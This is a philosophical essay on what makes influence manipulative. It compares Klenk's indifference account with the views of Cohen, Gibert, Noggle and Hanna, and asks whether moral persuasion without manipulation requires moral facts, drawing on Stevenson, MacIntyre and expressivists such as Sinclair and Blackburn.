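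A persuader can want her method to work and still be motivated to reveal reasons. Even a scrupulous persuader prefers an argument that Ben will follow to one that he won't. She chooses it because it works by revealing reasons, which is no more manipulative than speaking loudly enough for him to hear.

It also helps to separate the motive for choosing a method from the motive for wanting the result. In Cohen's example, David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but he really wants her friend to come along. Cohen thinks this is manipulative if David approached Dina knowing that she was attracted to him, but not if she asked for his advice. Cohen concludes that we need a feel for such details before we can apply a definition like Gorin's. But Klenk's account can explain the difference. David's hope of seeing the friend explains why he wants Dina to come, not why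 he chose to mention the useful people, and he is too honest to offer her a bad reason. If he also counted on her taking his advice as a sign of interest, he was using a second method, which he didn't choose in order to reveal reasons.

We can divide almost any influence in the same way, which is a problem for this explanation. Ada might choose a sound argument because it reveals reasons and then wait until Ben is in a good mood to present it. Marshall argues that people often hold political beliefs for personal reasons, such as fitting in with their friends, and that a persuader who quietly uses these reasons while arguing about the issue is treating them like puppet strings. On this view, she would be manipulating people even if her arguments were good. We also can't always divide an influence neatly. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) describes rational persuasion and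 non-argumentative influence as often being two aspects of the same thing.

So Klenk can keep the claim that manipulation is all or nothing, but only for single choices. Each thing Ada does to persuade Ben is either manipulative or not, but their whole conversation can be more or less manipulative, depending on how many of these choices she made just for effect and how much those choices mattered. People usually apply the word "manipulative" to whole conversations, campaigns and relationships, so Sunstein's sliding scale fits much ordinary usage better.

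### Cohen's cluster and Gibert's rights

None of this would surprise Cohen, because he doesn't think manipulation has an essence. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, another chapter of the 2025 book, he lists ten features that bear on whether an influence is manipulative. They include getting into someone's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, hiding what one is doing, acting for one's own benefit and making someone a pawn in a larger plan. None of them is necessary, but the more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case, so there is no sharp boundary. Mike's guilt trip is fairly typical even if he is sincere, Ada's joke is far from typical, and Anna's silence is in between.

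These verdicts are closer to what people would say than Klenk's are. But a list of features doesn't explain why they belong together, and Klenk can offer an explanation. Someone who cares only about what works will exploit weaknesses and hide his intentions when that is useful, and won't bother when it isn't. These features should therefore often occur together, though none should be present every time. The explanation doesn't cover the sincere Mike, who plays on Janice's guilt without being indifferent. So indifference may be a common source of manipulation even if some cases don't involve it.

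Gibert thinks we can say when manipulation is wrong without first settling what it is. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she criticises the usual assumption that we can explain why manipulation is wrong without mentioning any other wrong. On her view, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer's reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), describes two of her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters seem cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he takes foolish risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong.

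Klenk can agree about these examples, since he doesn't think indifference is always wrong. But they challenge his explanation of the wrongful cases, which appeals to respect for agency. The saleswoman is as indifferent to her customer's reasons as any fraudster. If she does nothing wrong and the fraudster does, something other than indifference must explain the difference, and an obvious candidate is the violation of a right, such as the right not to be cheated.

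Parmer is not convinced by the examples, because it is controversial whether sharp tactics in sport, negotiation and the courtroom are acceptable. Where they are acceptable, this may be because the conventions of a competition lift a general ban on manipulation. That explanation seems right for the basketball player, who has agreed to play a game, but it is less convincing for the customer, who only came in to buy a sweater.

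Parmer's other objection is stronger. People constantly complain that someone manipulated them, and Gibert has to explain why they are mistaken about what wronged them. In one of her examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violated Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer replies that it is ad hoc to accept this right but deny a right not to be manipulated, since the two are so similar.

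Mike's guilt trip is even harder for Gibert, because Mike doesn't mislead anyone. Janice has a right to decide where she goes on holiday, but Mike left that decision to her. Gibert could say that Mike did nothing wrong, which many people would find hard to accept, or that Janice had a right not to have her father work on her guilt until she gave in. That right would be hard to explain without referring to manipulation.

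## Which reasons have to be revealed

Mike told Janice that her parents would be sick with fear, and on Klenk's account it matters whether he said so to show her a reason to stay at home. Mike thought their fear was a reason, but Janice might not have cared about it, or might have had good evidence that they would calm down as soon as she rang from the hotel. We can't say whether someone meant to reveal reasons until we know what counts as a reason, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection to Gorin also applies to Klenk.

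### Four kinds of reason

"Reasons" could refer to at least four things here:

1. Objective reasons exist whatever anyone thinks. Thin ice is a reason not to skate on a pond, even if everybody believes the ice is thick.
2. Internal reasons are those that the target could reach by sound deliberation from things that already motivate him. A skater who wants to stay dry has an internal reason to keep off thin ice, whether or not he knows that it is thin.
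3. Evidential reasons are those that the target's evidence supports. If every sign tells the skater that the ice is thick, he has no evidential reason to keep off it.
4. The influencer's reasons are whatever she believes to count in favour of the response she wants. If she thinks the ice is thin, she will think the skater has a reason to keep off it, even if she is wrong.

The term "internal reasons" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in a 1979 essay that all reasons for action are internal. For Williams, a person's motivations include loyalties, projects and habits of judgment as well as desires, and sound deliberation corrects mistakes. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he believes he does.

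Williams also discussed a story by Henry James in which a family urges a young man, Owen Wingrave, to become a soldier like his ancestors. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about would lead him to join the army, then on Williams's view he has no reason to join, however much his family insists that he has. His father might give a speech so stirring that Owen came to want to be a soldier, but this wouldn't show that Owen had recognized a reason he already had.

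In everyday cases, the four kinds of reason usually coincide. If a waiter recommends the mushroom pie because Ben loves mushrooms, Ben has a reason of all four kinds to order it, as long as both are right about what is in the pie. The kinds no longer coincide when people tell someone, as they often do in moral arguments, that he has a reason to do something he doesn't want to do.

### Kelly's appeal to donkeys

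Klenk's story about Kelly and Bart shows how much can depend on which reasons have to be revealed. Bart loves donkeys and firmly believes that anyone associated with them ought to hold office, so once Kelly connects Biden with donkeys, Bart can infer that he should vote for Biden. In the story, Biden is the right candidate, but Bart can't take in the evidence for this.

If Kelly has to aim at revealing objective reasons, he is manipulating Bart. A party's symbol is irrelevant to how well its candidate would govern. Kelly presumably knows this, and his appeal shows Bart nothing relevant.

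If revealing internal reasons is enough, Kelly may not have manipulated Bart. Perhaps Bart wants to see friends of the donkey in office for its own sake, as other people want to see someone from their home town there. The symbol then gives him a reason to vote for Biden, though a silly one, and Kelly might have made the appeal to point it out. But if Bart favoured such candidates only because he falsely believed they governed better, he would be in the same position as the man with the petrol.

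Even in the version that favours Kelly, this defence covers only his influence on how Bart votes, because Williams was writing about reasons for action. Kelly also gets Bart to *believe* that Biden is the right candidate, and being fond of donkeys is no reason to believe that.

On the evidential reading, Kelly is again manipulating Bart, assuming Bart has no evidence for his faith in donkeys. All the information Bart can take in supports voting for Donald Trump, and Kelly leads him away from it. But on this reading even an honest Kelly would find it hard to give Bart reasons to vote for Biden. Suppose he showed Bart an accurate report on Biden's record from a newspaper that Bart has grounds to distrust. The report contains objective reasons to vote for Biden, but it gives Bart no evidential reason until Kelly also gives him grounds to trust the newspaper.

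If the influencer's own view of reasons decides the matter, then whether Kelly manipulates Bart depends on what Kelly believes. Klenk describes him as an "internalist about epistemic justification". Roughly, Kelly thinks a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it. (This is unrelated to Williams's internalism about reasons.) So Kelly thinks that Bart would not be justified in preferring Biden, and he presumably thinks that donkeys are irrelevant. He is therefore manipulating Bart. But he wouldn't be if he shared Bart's view that donkeys matter, or if he had read Williams and concluded that Bart's enthusiasm gave him a reason. It seems odd that Kelly could stop being a manipulator by changing his mind about the philosophy of reasons while saying exactly the same thing to Bart.

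Klenk's hesitation about the case is understandable if "reasons" can mean all these things, but some readings seem worse than others. The internal reading is too lenient about peer pressure. Ben wants his friends to think well of him, so when Ada warns him truthfully that they won't if he keeps ordering pork, she shows him an internal reason to stop. The internal reading can also be too strict. If nothing Ben cares about could lead him to care about pigs, Ada has no internal reason to reveal to him, and if she knew this, she couldn't try to change his attitude without manipulating him. This situation is less likely than it sounds, because Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation. A film might help Ben imagine life in a crate, and he might then find that he cares.

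The evidential reading has trouble with misleading evidence. Suppose Ben owns a respected book that greatly overstates how many pigs die on the way to slaughter. Ada knows the figure is wrong but reminds him of it anyway. His evidence supports the figure, so she has shown him an evidential reason, but this is hardly better than lying to him.

The objective reading and the influencer's reading differ less than they seem to, because Klenk's account is about what the influencer is trying to do. Ada can only try to reveal objective reasons to Ben by showing him what she takes to be objective reasons. If she does this sincerely and turns out to be wrong, she hasn't manipulated him on either reading. A sincere influencer can count as manipulative on one reading but not the other only if the account requires her method to succeed in revealing reasons.

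### Whose standards make something a fault

Trickery theorists have a similar dispute about what makes a mental state faulty. In 1996, Noggle considered three possible standards. One was objective, but he doubted that anyone could say what it was. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for telling which facts are relevant to a decision.

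The standard could also be the target's own. One of Noggle's footnotes, which adapts a referee's suggestion, describes a case that counts against this. Two rivals are having dinner with the person they both hope to win over. One is a chemist who tends to brood about his work at the table, which annoys their companion. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry to start him brooding. The chemist may be grateful for what he considers relevant information, but his rival has still manipulated him.

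Noggle chose the influencer's own standard, partly because prohibiting manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are doing it. Mills had already used this standard, since her manipulator knows that his reasons are bad.

Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. In a 2015 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he describes manipulation, or at least some types of it, as the intentional use of nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". By this definition, the influencer must intend to use the means, but she need not intend to worsen the deliberation or know that she has.

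Noggle and Hanna can probably agree that Kelly manipulates Bart. Klenk thinks the trickery account implies this because of Kelly's views about justification. A simpler explanation is that one of Noggle's ideals is that people should attend to what is relevant, and Kelly draws Bart's attention to something Kelly presumably thinks is irrelevant.

If Kelly sincerely believes in donkeys, he isn't manipulating Bart on Noggle's standard, but he may be on Hanna's. In other cases the verdicts are reversed. Suppose the owner of a vegetarian restaurant privately thinks that the suffering of pigs doesn't matter at all, but describes it movingly to Ben so that he will book a table. If it does matter, she has improved Ben's deliberation, and on an objective standard she hasn't manipulated him. Noggle and Klenk would both say that she has, and they seem right. Noggle's reason would be that she is trying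 to make Ben feel something she thinks is out of place, and Klenk's would be that she would have said anything that filled her tables.

Sincere influencers are harder for Noggle to account for. The philosopher Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but believes in what he is doing. Noggle replied that the advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The comparison is fair, but the eccentric's followers still end up with a false belief, and they might reasonably want a word for what happened to them.

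Perhaps the two standards answer different questions. Noggle takes *acting* manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as his basic notion, and the influencer's standard suits that notion well. An objective standard seems more natural when we ask whether someone has led the target astray. This might explain why Barnhill finds that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

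Noggle's 2025 book, which extends his account to pressure, involves the same choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgment. But whether something is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Voting for the donkey candidate is not a mistake in Bart's own view, but it is one given his evidence. Given the facts, it is the right vote for a bad reason.

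Pressure has to be judged by the target's own standard. Janice can give in to Mike against her own better judgment even if he thinks she has finally come to her senses. The chemist's case shows that this standard doesn't work for trickery, so a theory meant to unify trickery and pressure may need a different standard for each. Noggle also suggests that we could restate the theory in terms of tracking reasons, but we would still have to ask which reasons. He raises the same question about Gorin and Renzo in his encyclopedia article.

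### What Klenk's definitions presuppose

Klenk doesn't choose between the four kinds of reason. In a footnote to *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), he calls the nature of the ideal of revealing reasons an open question and refers readers to Noggle and Hanna. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that Noggle's arguments against objective norms are powerful, but also that the problem of identifying such norms depends on "one's metaethical predilections", meaning one's views about the nature of morality and other norms. His texts also differ on the more basic question of whether the account needs there to be any reasons at all.

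The definition in *(Online) manipulation* does not seem to require that the reasons exist, since its "eventually existing reasons" are only reasons that may exist. A hunter who fires into a thicket without caring whether anyone is in there is reckless even if the thicket is empty. Similarly, an influencer can disregard whether her method reveals reasons even if there are none to reveal. Someone can also try to reveal reasons that don't exist. So we can use this definition to tell manipulators from other influencers without first establishing that the target has any reason to do what the influencer wants.

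The two conditions in *Interpersonal Manipulation* are more demanding. To satisfy Negligence II, the influencer's method has to reveal reasons, so the reasons have to exist. Klenk's explanation of "reason-revealing" also implies this, since the target has to recognise the reasons. If there were no moral reasons, anyone who tried to change another person's moral attitudes by showing him moral reasons would count as a manipulator under these conditions, however sincere she was.

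This is a little less drastic than it sounds, because the conditions don't require the reasons to be *decisive*. If the suffering of pigs counts against factory farming but something else outweighs it, Ada's conclusion is false, but she still shows Ben a genuine reason. She would have nothing to reveal only if the suffering didn't count at all.

Klenk also calls reason-revealing "as it were, an internalist notion". He explains that the target has to respond to the reasons herself and not just happen to do what they support. This requirement concerns how she responds to reasons, not where they come from, so the reasons need not be internal in Williams's sense. Ben could meet it by recognising an objective reason that had no connection with anything he cared about before, if there are such reasons.

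In the 2023 paper, Klenk adopts what he calls a narrow reading, on which only the influencer's motives count. A company that tries to reveal reasons and fails isn't manipulating anyone, but one that reveals them by chance while trying to do something else is. This reading leaves no room for Negligence II, and the account no longer requires that reasons exist. It also no longer counts Ada, who is muddled but sincere, as a manipulator, as the two conditions did.

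A year later, however, Klenk (2024) wrote in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* that the indifference view is committed to an ideal that "presupposes that there are reasons" for and against beliefs, desires and emotions. According to this ideal, people who influence others should aim to reveal those reasons.

These texts are less inconsistent than they look, because an ideal can presuppose more than a definition does. We can tell whether someone is looking for treasure without knowing whether there is any, but it would be strange to say that everyone *ought* to look for treasure if there were none. Similarly, Klenk's account of what manipulation is needs only the idea of a reason, provided that he drops Negligence II. But his explanation of why people should avoid manipulation, when they should, requires that reasons exist. The objection that the indifference view assumes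 the existence of reasons therefore applies only to some versions of the view.

### Who decides what someone's reasons are

Klenk's remark about what the ideal presupposes comes from a reply to Franke, who had raised a political worry about the ideal. They were discussing algorithmic transparency, which means telling people how an automated system makes decisions about them. Klenk had argued that such transparency can be manipulative. For example, a company might explain its credit-rating algorithm in whatever way makes customers trust it, without trying to show them whether they have reason to.

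*Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (Franke, 2024) connects this argument with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, which is living as one's "higher self" would. In a metaphor Klenk borrows from Ian Carter, negative liberty is about how many doors are open to you and positive liberty is about your reasons for going through them. Berlin thought positive liberty was valuable but also dangerous. External constraints are easier to identify than what someone's higher self wants, and people in power can claim to know this and then impose their own plans.

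Franke thinks that someone who tries to improve people's decisions by revealing reasons to them is promoting their positive liberty. He urges caution about this ideal because it needs interpretation, which may be "hard to square with due process and rule of law". Officials who try to stop companies from influencing people without revealing reasons might end up deciding what people's real reasons are. Franke accepts that the link between Klenk's account and positive liberty is indirect. He thinks a rival account, on which manipulators exploit people's vulnerabilities, may call for even more caution.

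Klenk replies that his view is closer to negative liberty, because revealing reasons is largely a matter of giving people good information, and people can't use options they don't know about. He adds that accurate information can still be useless. If a company tells you that its algorithm determines your credit rating, but you don't know what a credit rating is, the company has revealed no reasons to you.

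This reply doesn't quite remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what the information must be good enough for. That is easy with credit ratings, because nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants to get it and not pay too much. The information they need is whatever helps them do that, and it can be identified without asking what their higher selves would want.

Klenk also says that the indifference view describes an ideal process and doesn't tell people what to believe, want or feel. He compares it with accounts of positive liberty that look only at how people form their desires, which philosophers have proposed partly to avoid Berlin's problem. This seems right as far as it goes. An official who claims to know your true interests and forces or tricks you into pursuing them isn't revealing any reasons to you, and so falls short of Klenk's ideal. The view therefore gives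 no support to someone who wants to impose your higher self on you, which was Berlin's main fear.

There is still a risk that officials will use the view against other people who are trying to influence you. How serious this is depends on which reasons an influencer has to reveal. If only her own beliefs about reasons matter, officials need to find out whether she was sincere, which is difficult but doesn't require them to know what your reasons are. If she has to succeed in revealing objective reasons, officials need a view about what those reasons are. Internal reasons may carry a similar risk, even though they depend on what you already care about, because they are the reasons you would recognise if you deliberated soundly with all your mistakes corrected. Claiming to know what you would want under those conditions sounds very much like claiming to know your higher self.

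Finally, since Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, he can say that anyone who wants to regulate indifferent influence has to give a further argument. He also suspects that Franke's worry is too broad, because it would also count against appeals to values such as autonomy and justice in AI ethics, which someone with an agenda could likewise interpret to suit himself.

The further argument is probably the best protection against the danger Franke describes, especially in moral and political matters. An official doesn't have to take sides on anything very controversial to check whether a lender told its customers what they would pay. But to decide whether Ada's film revealed an objective reason to give up pork, he would first have to decide whether the suffering of pigs matters at all.

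## Whether moral persuasion needs moral facts

An official who tried to work out whether the suffering of pigs matters might fail because there is no fact to discover. It would then be unclear what Ada could reveal to Ben by showing him her film, or even by giving him her best argument. One can turn this worry into an argument that the indifference view depends on moral realism:

1. Someone who sets out to change another person's moral attitudes avoids manipulating him only if she chooses her method in order to reveal reasons to him.
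2. Nobody can reveal what doesn't exist.
3. Reasons for moral attitudes exist only if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
4. So if moral realism is false, all moral persuasion is manipulation.

If the argument is sound and there are no moral facts, Ada's argument about the pigs is manipulative, just like her lie about Ben's friends. A realist might find that absurd and conclude there must be moral facts. A cynic might accept it and say that moral talk has only ever been people manipulating each other. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, uses "persuasion" to mean offering someone reasons in order to change his mind about a moral matter, and treats this as an essential way of recognising his rational agency. If there were no such reasons, nobody could recognise anyone's rational agency in this way.

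### Stevenson and MacIntyre

A similar worry arose over emotivism, a forerunner of expressivism that the American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he thought people use moral language to express their attitudes and to influence those of others. One of his models for "this is good" was "I approve of this; do so as well". He considered the command in it too blunt, because moral talk guides people more than it commands them, and often aims at mutual understanding.

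Mahon (2013), in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, quotes a 1937 example of Stevenson's. Two people, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold, argue about whether a public dole would be good. They may still disagree after agreeing on all the effects it would have. Stevenson says no rational method can then settle the matter. But the sympathetic man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to share his sympathy. Stevenson calls this method persuasive rather than rational, and sees no reason to neglect it. Ada's film might work on Ben in the same way.

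In his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson divided the verbal methods of changing attitudes into those that give reasons and those that rely on such things as emotive words, metaphor and tone of voice. This division doesn't separate honest influence from manipulative influence, because Stevenson counts as a reason any factual statement "which any speaker considers likely to alter attitudes". Ada's lie about Ben's friends counts as a reason because it is a factual statement that she expects to change his attitude. Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belongs with the other methods.

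Stevenson's colleague Richard Brandt objected that some considerations that move people are plainly irrelevant. A man might turn against socialised medicine because approving of it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Stevenson replied that calling this consideration irrelevant means saying that it *ought not* to influence the man. Most people would say so, but that is a normative judgment, and Stevenson wanted only to understand how people argue about ethics. So his definition covers whatever people may offer as a reason, good or bad.

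Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that emotivism leaves no "genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains his reasoning. Scientists can argue rationally because they agree on what counts as good scientific practice, and moral argument would similarly need some agreement about what is good for human beings. If moral judgments only express preferences, people have no such standard to appeal to. They can only try to influence each other's feelings, and so they treat each other as means to their own ends. In a passage that Mahon quotes, MacIntyre calls the considerations they mention "psychological reinforcements". This is close to Mills's claim that manipulators use reasons as causal levers, except that MacIntyre thinks it would be true of everyone.

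MacIntyre seems right that Stevenson's definition of a reason doesn't separate Ada's argument from her lie. But leaving a distinction out of a theory doesn't show that the distinction doesn't exist. A linguist can explain how people use the word "rude" without saying which people are rude, and this doesn't mean that no one is. Stevenson gave this kind of reply to Brandt.

Ada can also care *how* she changes Ben's attitude even if emotivism is true. She may want him to disapprove of factory farming because he has seen how the pigs live, and refuse to get the same result with a lie. *Defending non-cognitivism as an empirical theory* describes Stevenson's "dynamic use" of language as involving the manipulation of others, but it seems to use the word for influence of any kind. Even if the purpose of moral talk is to influence people, it doesn't follow that everyone who engages in it will use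 any method that works.

R. M. Hare wanted to keep the distinction without appealing to moral facts. He took moral judgments to be a kind of prescription, and according to the New World Encyclopedia he meant his 1952 book *The Language of Morals* to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. One of his objections was that Stevenson confused what speakers do in saying something with the effect they hope to have. A woman whose husband always does the opposite of what she asks might tell him to keep the window closed because she wants him to open it. Telling him to do something is therefore different from trying to get him to do it. Likewise, Ada can tell Ben that factory farming is wrong without being ready to make him believe it by any available means. MacIntyre thought his attack on emotivism also worked against Hare, as *The Problems with Emotivism*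 (2000) points out in defending him.

MacIntyre's second charge is about modern people. He thought emotivism was false as an account of what moral words mean but largely correct about how people now use them. In his view, people appeal to an impersonal standard when they are really just trying to get their way. If he is right, a great many moral persuaders are indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. But their indifference comes from their motives, and they would be no better if moral facts existed and they ignored them.

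### The preacher and the error theorist

The dependence argument relies on the word "reveal". Nobody can reveal a reason that doesn't exist, but people can try to, and the most plausible versions of Klenk's account require only that an influencer try. The argument therefore fails as it stands, because even if there are no reasons to reveal, it doesn't follow that all moral persuaders are manipulators.

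Suppose a preacher tells Ben that God put animals in our care and that factory farming betrays this trust. If there is no God, there is no trust to betray, so the preacher is wrong about which reasons there are and has revealed none to Ben. But he still isn't indifferent to whether Ben sees reasons. He chose his sermon because he thought it would show Ben a reason, and he would give it up if he stopped believing it. He would also be sorry to hear that Ben had agreed with him only because of the organ music.

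MacIntyre would disagree. In a passage that Olszynka quotes in *Some Problems of Alasdair MacIntyre's 'Emotivism Thesis'* (2016), he says that a speaker can feel sure he is appealing to impersonal criteria when he is only expressing his feelings "in a manipulative way". Olszynka finds inadvertent manipulation a peculiar idea. If the speaker isn't trying to manipulate anyone, he must at least influence them for this to count as manipulation. But MacIntyre also says that modern moral debates never end, because the two sides share no standard for settling them, and Olszynka takes this as a sign that people find it hard to influence each other's attitudes.

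One could defend MacIntyre by saying that the preacher deceives himself, and that his real aim is to get Ben to obey. Some preachers are surely like that. But we couldn't establish this about the preacher by showing that there is no God or that there are no moral facts.

The same is true of mistakes about morality as a whole. *The Pretensions of Moral Realism* (Sinclair 2012) explains that error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments represent the world as containing moral facts, but think it contains none. On this view, all positive moral judgments are false, though they may be useful. Suppose this theory is correct, and a realist and an error theorist each tell Ben, in the same words, that the suffering of pigs is a moral reason to oppose factory farming. The realist believes this and wants Ben to see it. The error theorist says it because she can't bear the thought of pigs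 in crates and has noticed that people do more about things they consider wrong. On Klenk's account, she is manipulating Ben and the realist isn't.

If realism is correct instead, both speakers have told Ben about a genuine reason, though the error theorist didn't mean to. Their purposes in speaking are the same as before, so the error theorist is still a manipulator and the realist still isn't. The verdict depends on what each speaker believes and wants, not on which of them is right about morality.

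Some philosophers defend what the error theorist does here. Sinclair (2016), in *Reasons, inescapability and persuasion*, describes Richard Joyce's view that statements about moral reasons are never true. Joyce thinks that making them can still be part of a worthwhile attempt to give people new desires, and so reasons they didn't have before. Bernard Williams made a similar suggestion. Persuading people this way may be good policy, but on Klenk's account it looks manipulative in the same way as promising Daniel chocolate, because it creates a reason rather than revealing one.

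An error theorist also has honest alternatives. She could describe the crates accurately, say how much she hates them, and leave Ben to find out whether he feels the same. If he already cares about animals, she could point out that buying pork conflicts with something he wants, which is a kind of reason Joyce accepts.

People's philosophical claims about reasons may also differ from what guides them when they talk to a friend. Imagine an error theorist who includes only typical scenes in her film and wants Ben to respond to the pigs, not the music. It would be odd to call her a manipulator just because she writes papers denying that there are moral reasons. She *treats* the pigs' suffering as a reason to disapprove of factory farming, and that seems enough to clear her of manipulation.

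We could also reject the claim that moral persuaders must aim to reveal reasons. Klenk's account has trouble with kindly influences such as Ada's joke about the parrot, and moral life contains similar cases. On the view of Susser and colleagues, Ada's argument isn't manipulative, because she hides nothing. This holds whether or not there are any reasons for her to reveal.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If there are no moral reasons, people who sincerely try to reveal them are like the preacher, who avoids manipulating Ben only because of his own mistake. If they learned that there were no such reasons, they would have to stop trying to reveal them or start pretending. This would be an uncomfortable basis for a distinction that matters so much to people. Whether we have to accept it depends on whether there could be moral reasons without the kind of moral facts that realists believe in.

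### Expressivists on reasons

In the 2016 paper, Sinclair points out that on most theories of reasons, a true statement about a reason describes some relation in the world. The theories differ on what the relation consists of. On some, for instance, it involves the person's desires, and on others it is a basic normative relation that we can't explain in other terms. Sinclair's own theory is expressivist and does without such a relation.

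In Sinclair's main example, Anna wants a drink and has the last glass of water, and Brian will die of thirst if she doesn't give it to him. Most people would say that she has a moral reason to give it to him, and they wouldn't take this back on learning that she doesn't care about him. Moral reasons seem to apply to us whatever we want. Sinclair explains this without appealing to moral facts, though it may look like evidence for them. Someone who says that Brian's thirst is a moral reason for Anna to give him the water expresses both a belief that he is thirsty and moral approval of Anna's being moved by his thirst to help him. Making such statements helps people coordinate what they respond to, as well as what they do. A large part of their purpose is to change what moves people, and nobody could use them to change what moves Anna if they were correct only when she already wanted to help.

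Sinclair writes about reasons for action, but we can extend the account to moral attitudes. When Ada tells Ben that the suffering of pigs is a reason to disapprove of factory farming, she expresses a belief that pigs suffer and approval of people who disapprove of factory farming because of it. The suffering is real whatever we think about metaethics, and she can reveal it to him in the hope that it will move him. Even if his friends agreed with her, she couldn't offer their agreement as a reason in the same way, because she doesn't approve of people who settle moral questions by asking their friends.

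On Sinclair's account, persuasion is part of the point of a reason statement, which may seem suspicious. When Ada says that the pigs' suffering is a reason, she draws Ben's attention to the pigs, but she also shows him what she approves of, and he might give up pork just to please her. Sinclair can answer that he is describing the function of a shared practice, not the motives of every speaker. The practice is meant to work by alerting people to features of their situation. Ada can use it in this way, and if she does, she will be disappointed to find that Ben was only trying to please her.

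Sinclair requires, however, that the approval concern how well the response guides action, not side benefits of responding that way. In Sinclair's example, an evil demon offers Barbara ten dollars if the sight of green objects moves her to pick them up. A friend might approve of her being moved this way for the sake of the money, but an object's colour still isn't a reason to pick it up. The theory of manipulation needs the same restriction. Without it, the activist who wants people to give up meat out of shame could defend herself by saying that she approved of their responding to what she directed them to.

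Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is a more general attempt to show that expressivists can talk about morality much as realists do. Ada might say that the suffering of pigs would matter even if nobody cared about it. Blackburn treats this as itself a moral claim, which expresses opposition to the idea that suffering matters only when people care about it. An expressivist can hold it as sincerely as anyone. She can also say that it is true, or even a fact, that cruelty is wrong, since in ordinary speech this adds little to "cruelty is wrong."

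In this light sense of "fact", Blackburn can agree that moral reasons require moral facts and that there are some. The dependence argument relies on a heavier sense, in which moral facts are part of the world and our moral statements describe them. Blackburn denies that moral reasons require facts in that sense, so he can accept everything Klenk's ideal presupposes about the existence of reasons and still reject moral realism.

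Expressivists also have to explain how people can be wrong about moral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson's explanation was that someone who says "many things that meet with my approval may not be right" shows that he is ready to change his mind, because there may be considerations he hasn't thought of that ought to sway him. Blackburn later proposed, similarly, that I am mistaken if I would give up my view after improving my outlook. Andy Egan objected that this lets me say that other people's most settled moral views are mistaken, but not that mine might be. His objection is awkward for Blackburn, but it hardly affects how we classify Ada. To find out whether she cares about reasons, we can ask whether she would drop an argument after noticing a flaw in it, and expressivists can ask that too.

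Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, says more about the pressure people put on each other in conversation. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that to call an act or a feeling rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. If Ada tells Ben that it makes sense to feel guilty about eating pork, she also presses him to accept the norms behind her remark. Gibbard thinks such pressure is sometimes unfair. He suggests asking, roughly, whether the speaker could reveal her grounds for the demand and still make it without browbeating her listener.

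Ada's lie about Ben's friends fails this test because it would stop working if she revealed that she had made it up. Her argument about the pigs passes easily. Mike's guilt trip is harder to judge. He never hid his grounds, so it fails only if going on about them all weekend was browbeating, and people have different norms about that. But to apply the test we need only norms about how hard people may press each other, not knowledge of whether there are moral facts.

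### One act and two verdicts

If calling something a reason expresses an attitude, people with different attitudes might classify the same influence differently, and there might be no neutral way to say which of them is wrong. Suppose Ben's aunt sincerely tells him that every time he eats pork, he dishonours his grandfather, who spent his life rescuing farm animals. Ada thinks family loyalty has nothing to do with whether factory farming is wrong, but Ben's uncle thinks it is an excellent reason to oppose the practice.

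If an influence were manipulative whenever it failed to reveal a reason, Ada would have to say that the aunt had manipulated Ben, and the uncle would deny it. Quasi-realism allows each to call the other mistaken, but in doing so they would only be expressing their attitudes to family loyalty again. Such a theory of manipulation would be little help to people who disagree about morality, the people who most need one.

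Ada and the uncle avoid this problem if they ask what the aunt was trying to do. Expressivists think that "family loyalty is a reason" expresses an attitude, but they regard "the aunt *thinks* that family loyalty is a reason" as an ordinary factual claim about her state of mind. Ada can therefore say that the aunt sincerely offered Ben a bad reason, and the uncle can say that she sincerely offered him a good one. They can also agree that she would have been manipulating him if she had never thought about the grandfather and simply knew that the appeal would work. It may be hard to find out what the aunt was thinking, but it is equally hard for realists.

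### What realism would add

Realists may feel that expressivists have kept the word "reason" but given up what it refers to. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Smith's claim that moral argument "only makes sense on the assumption that moral judgments are truth-assessable". This claim might trouble an emotivist who thinks that moral judgments are neither true nor false, but not Blackburn, who is happy to call them true or false.

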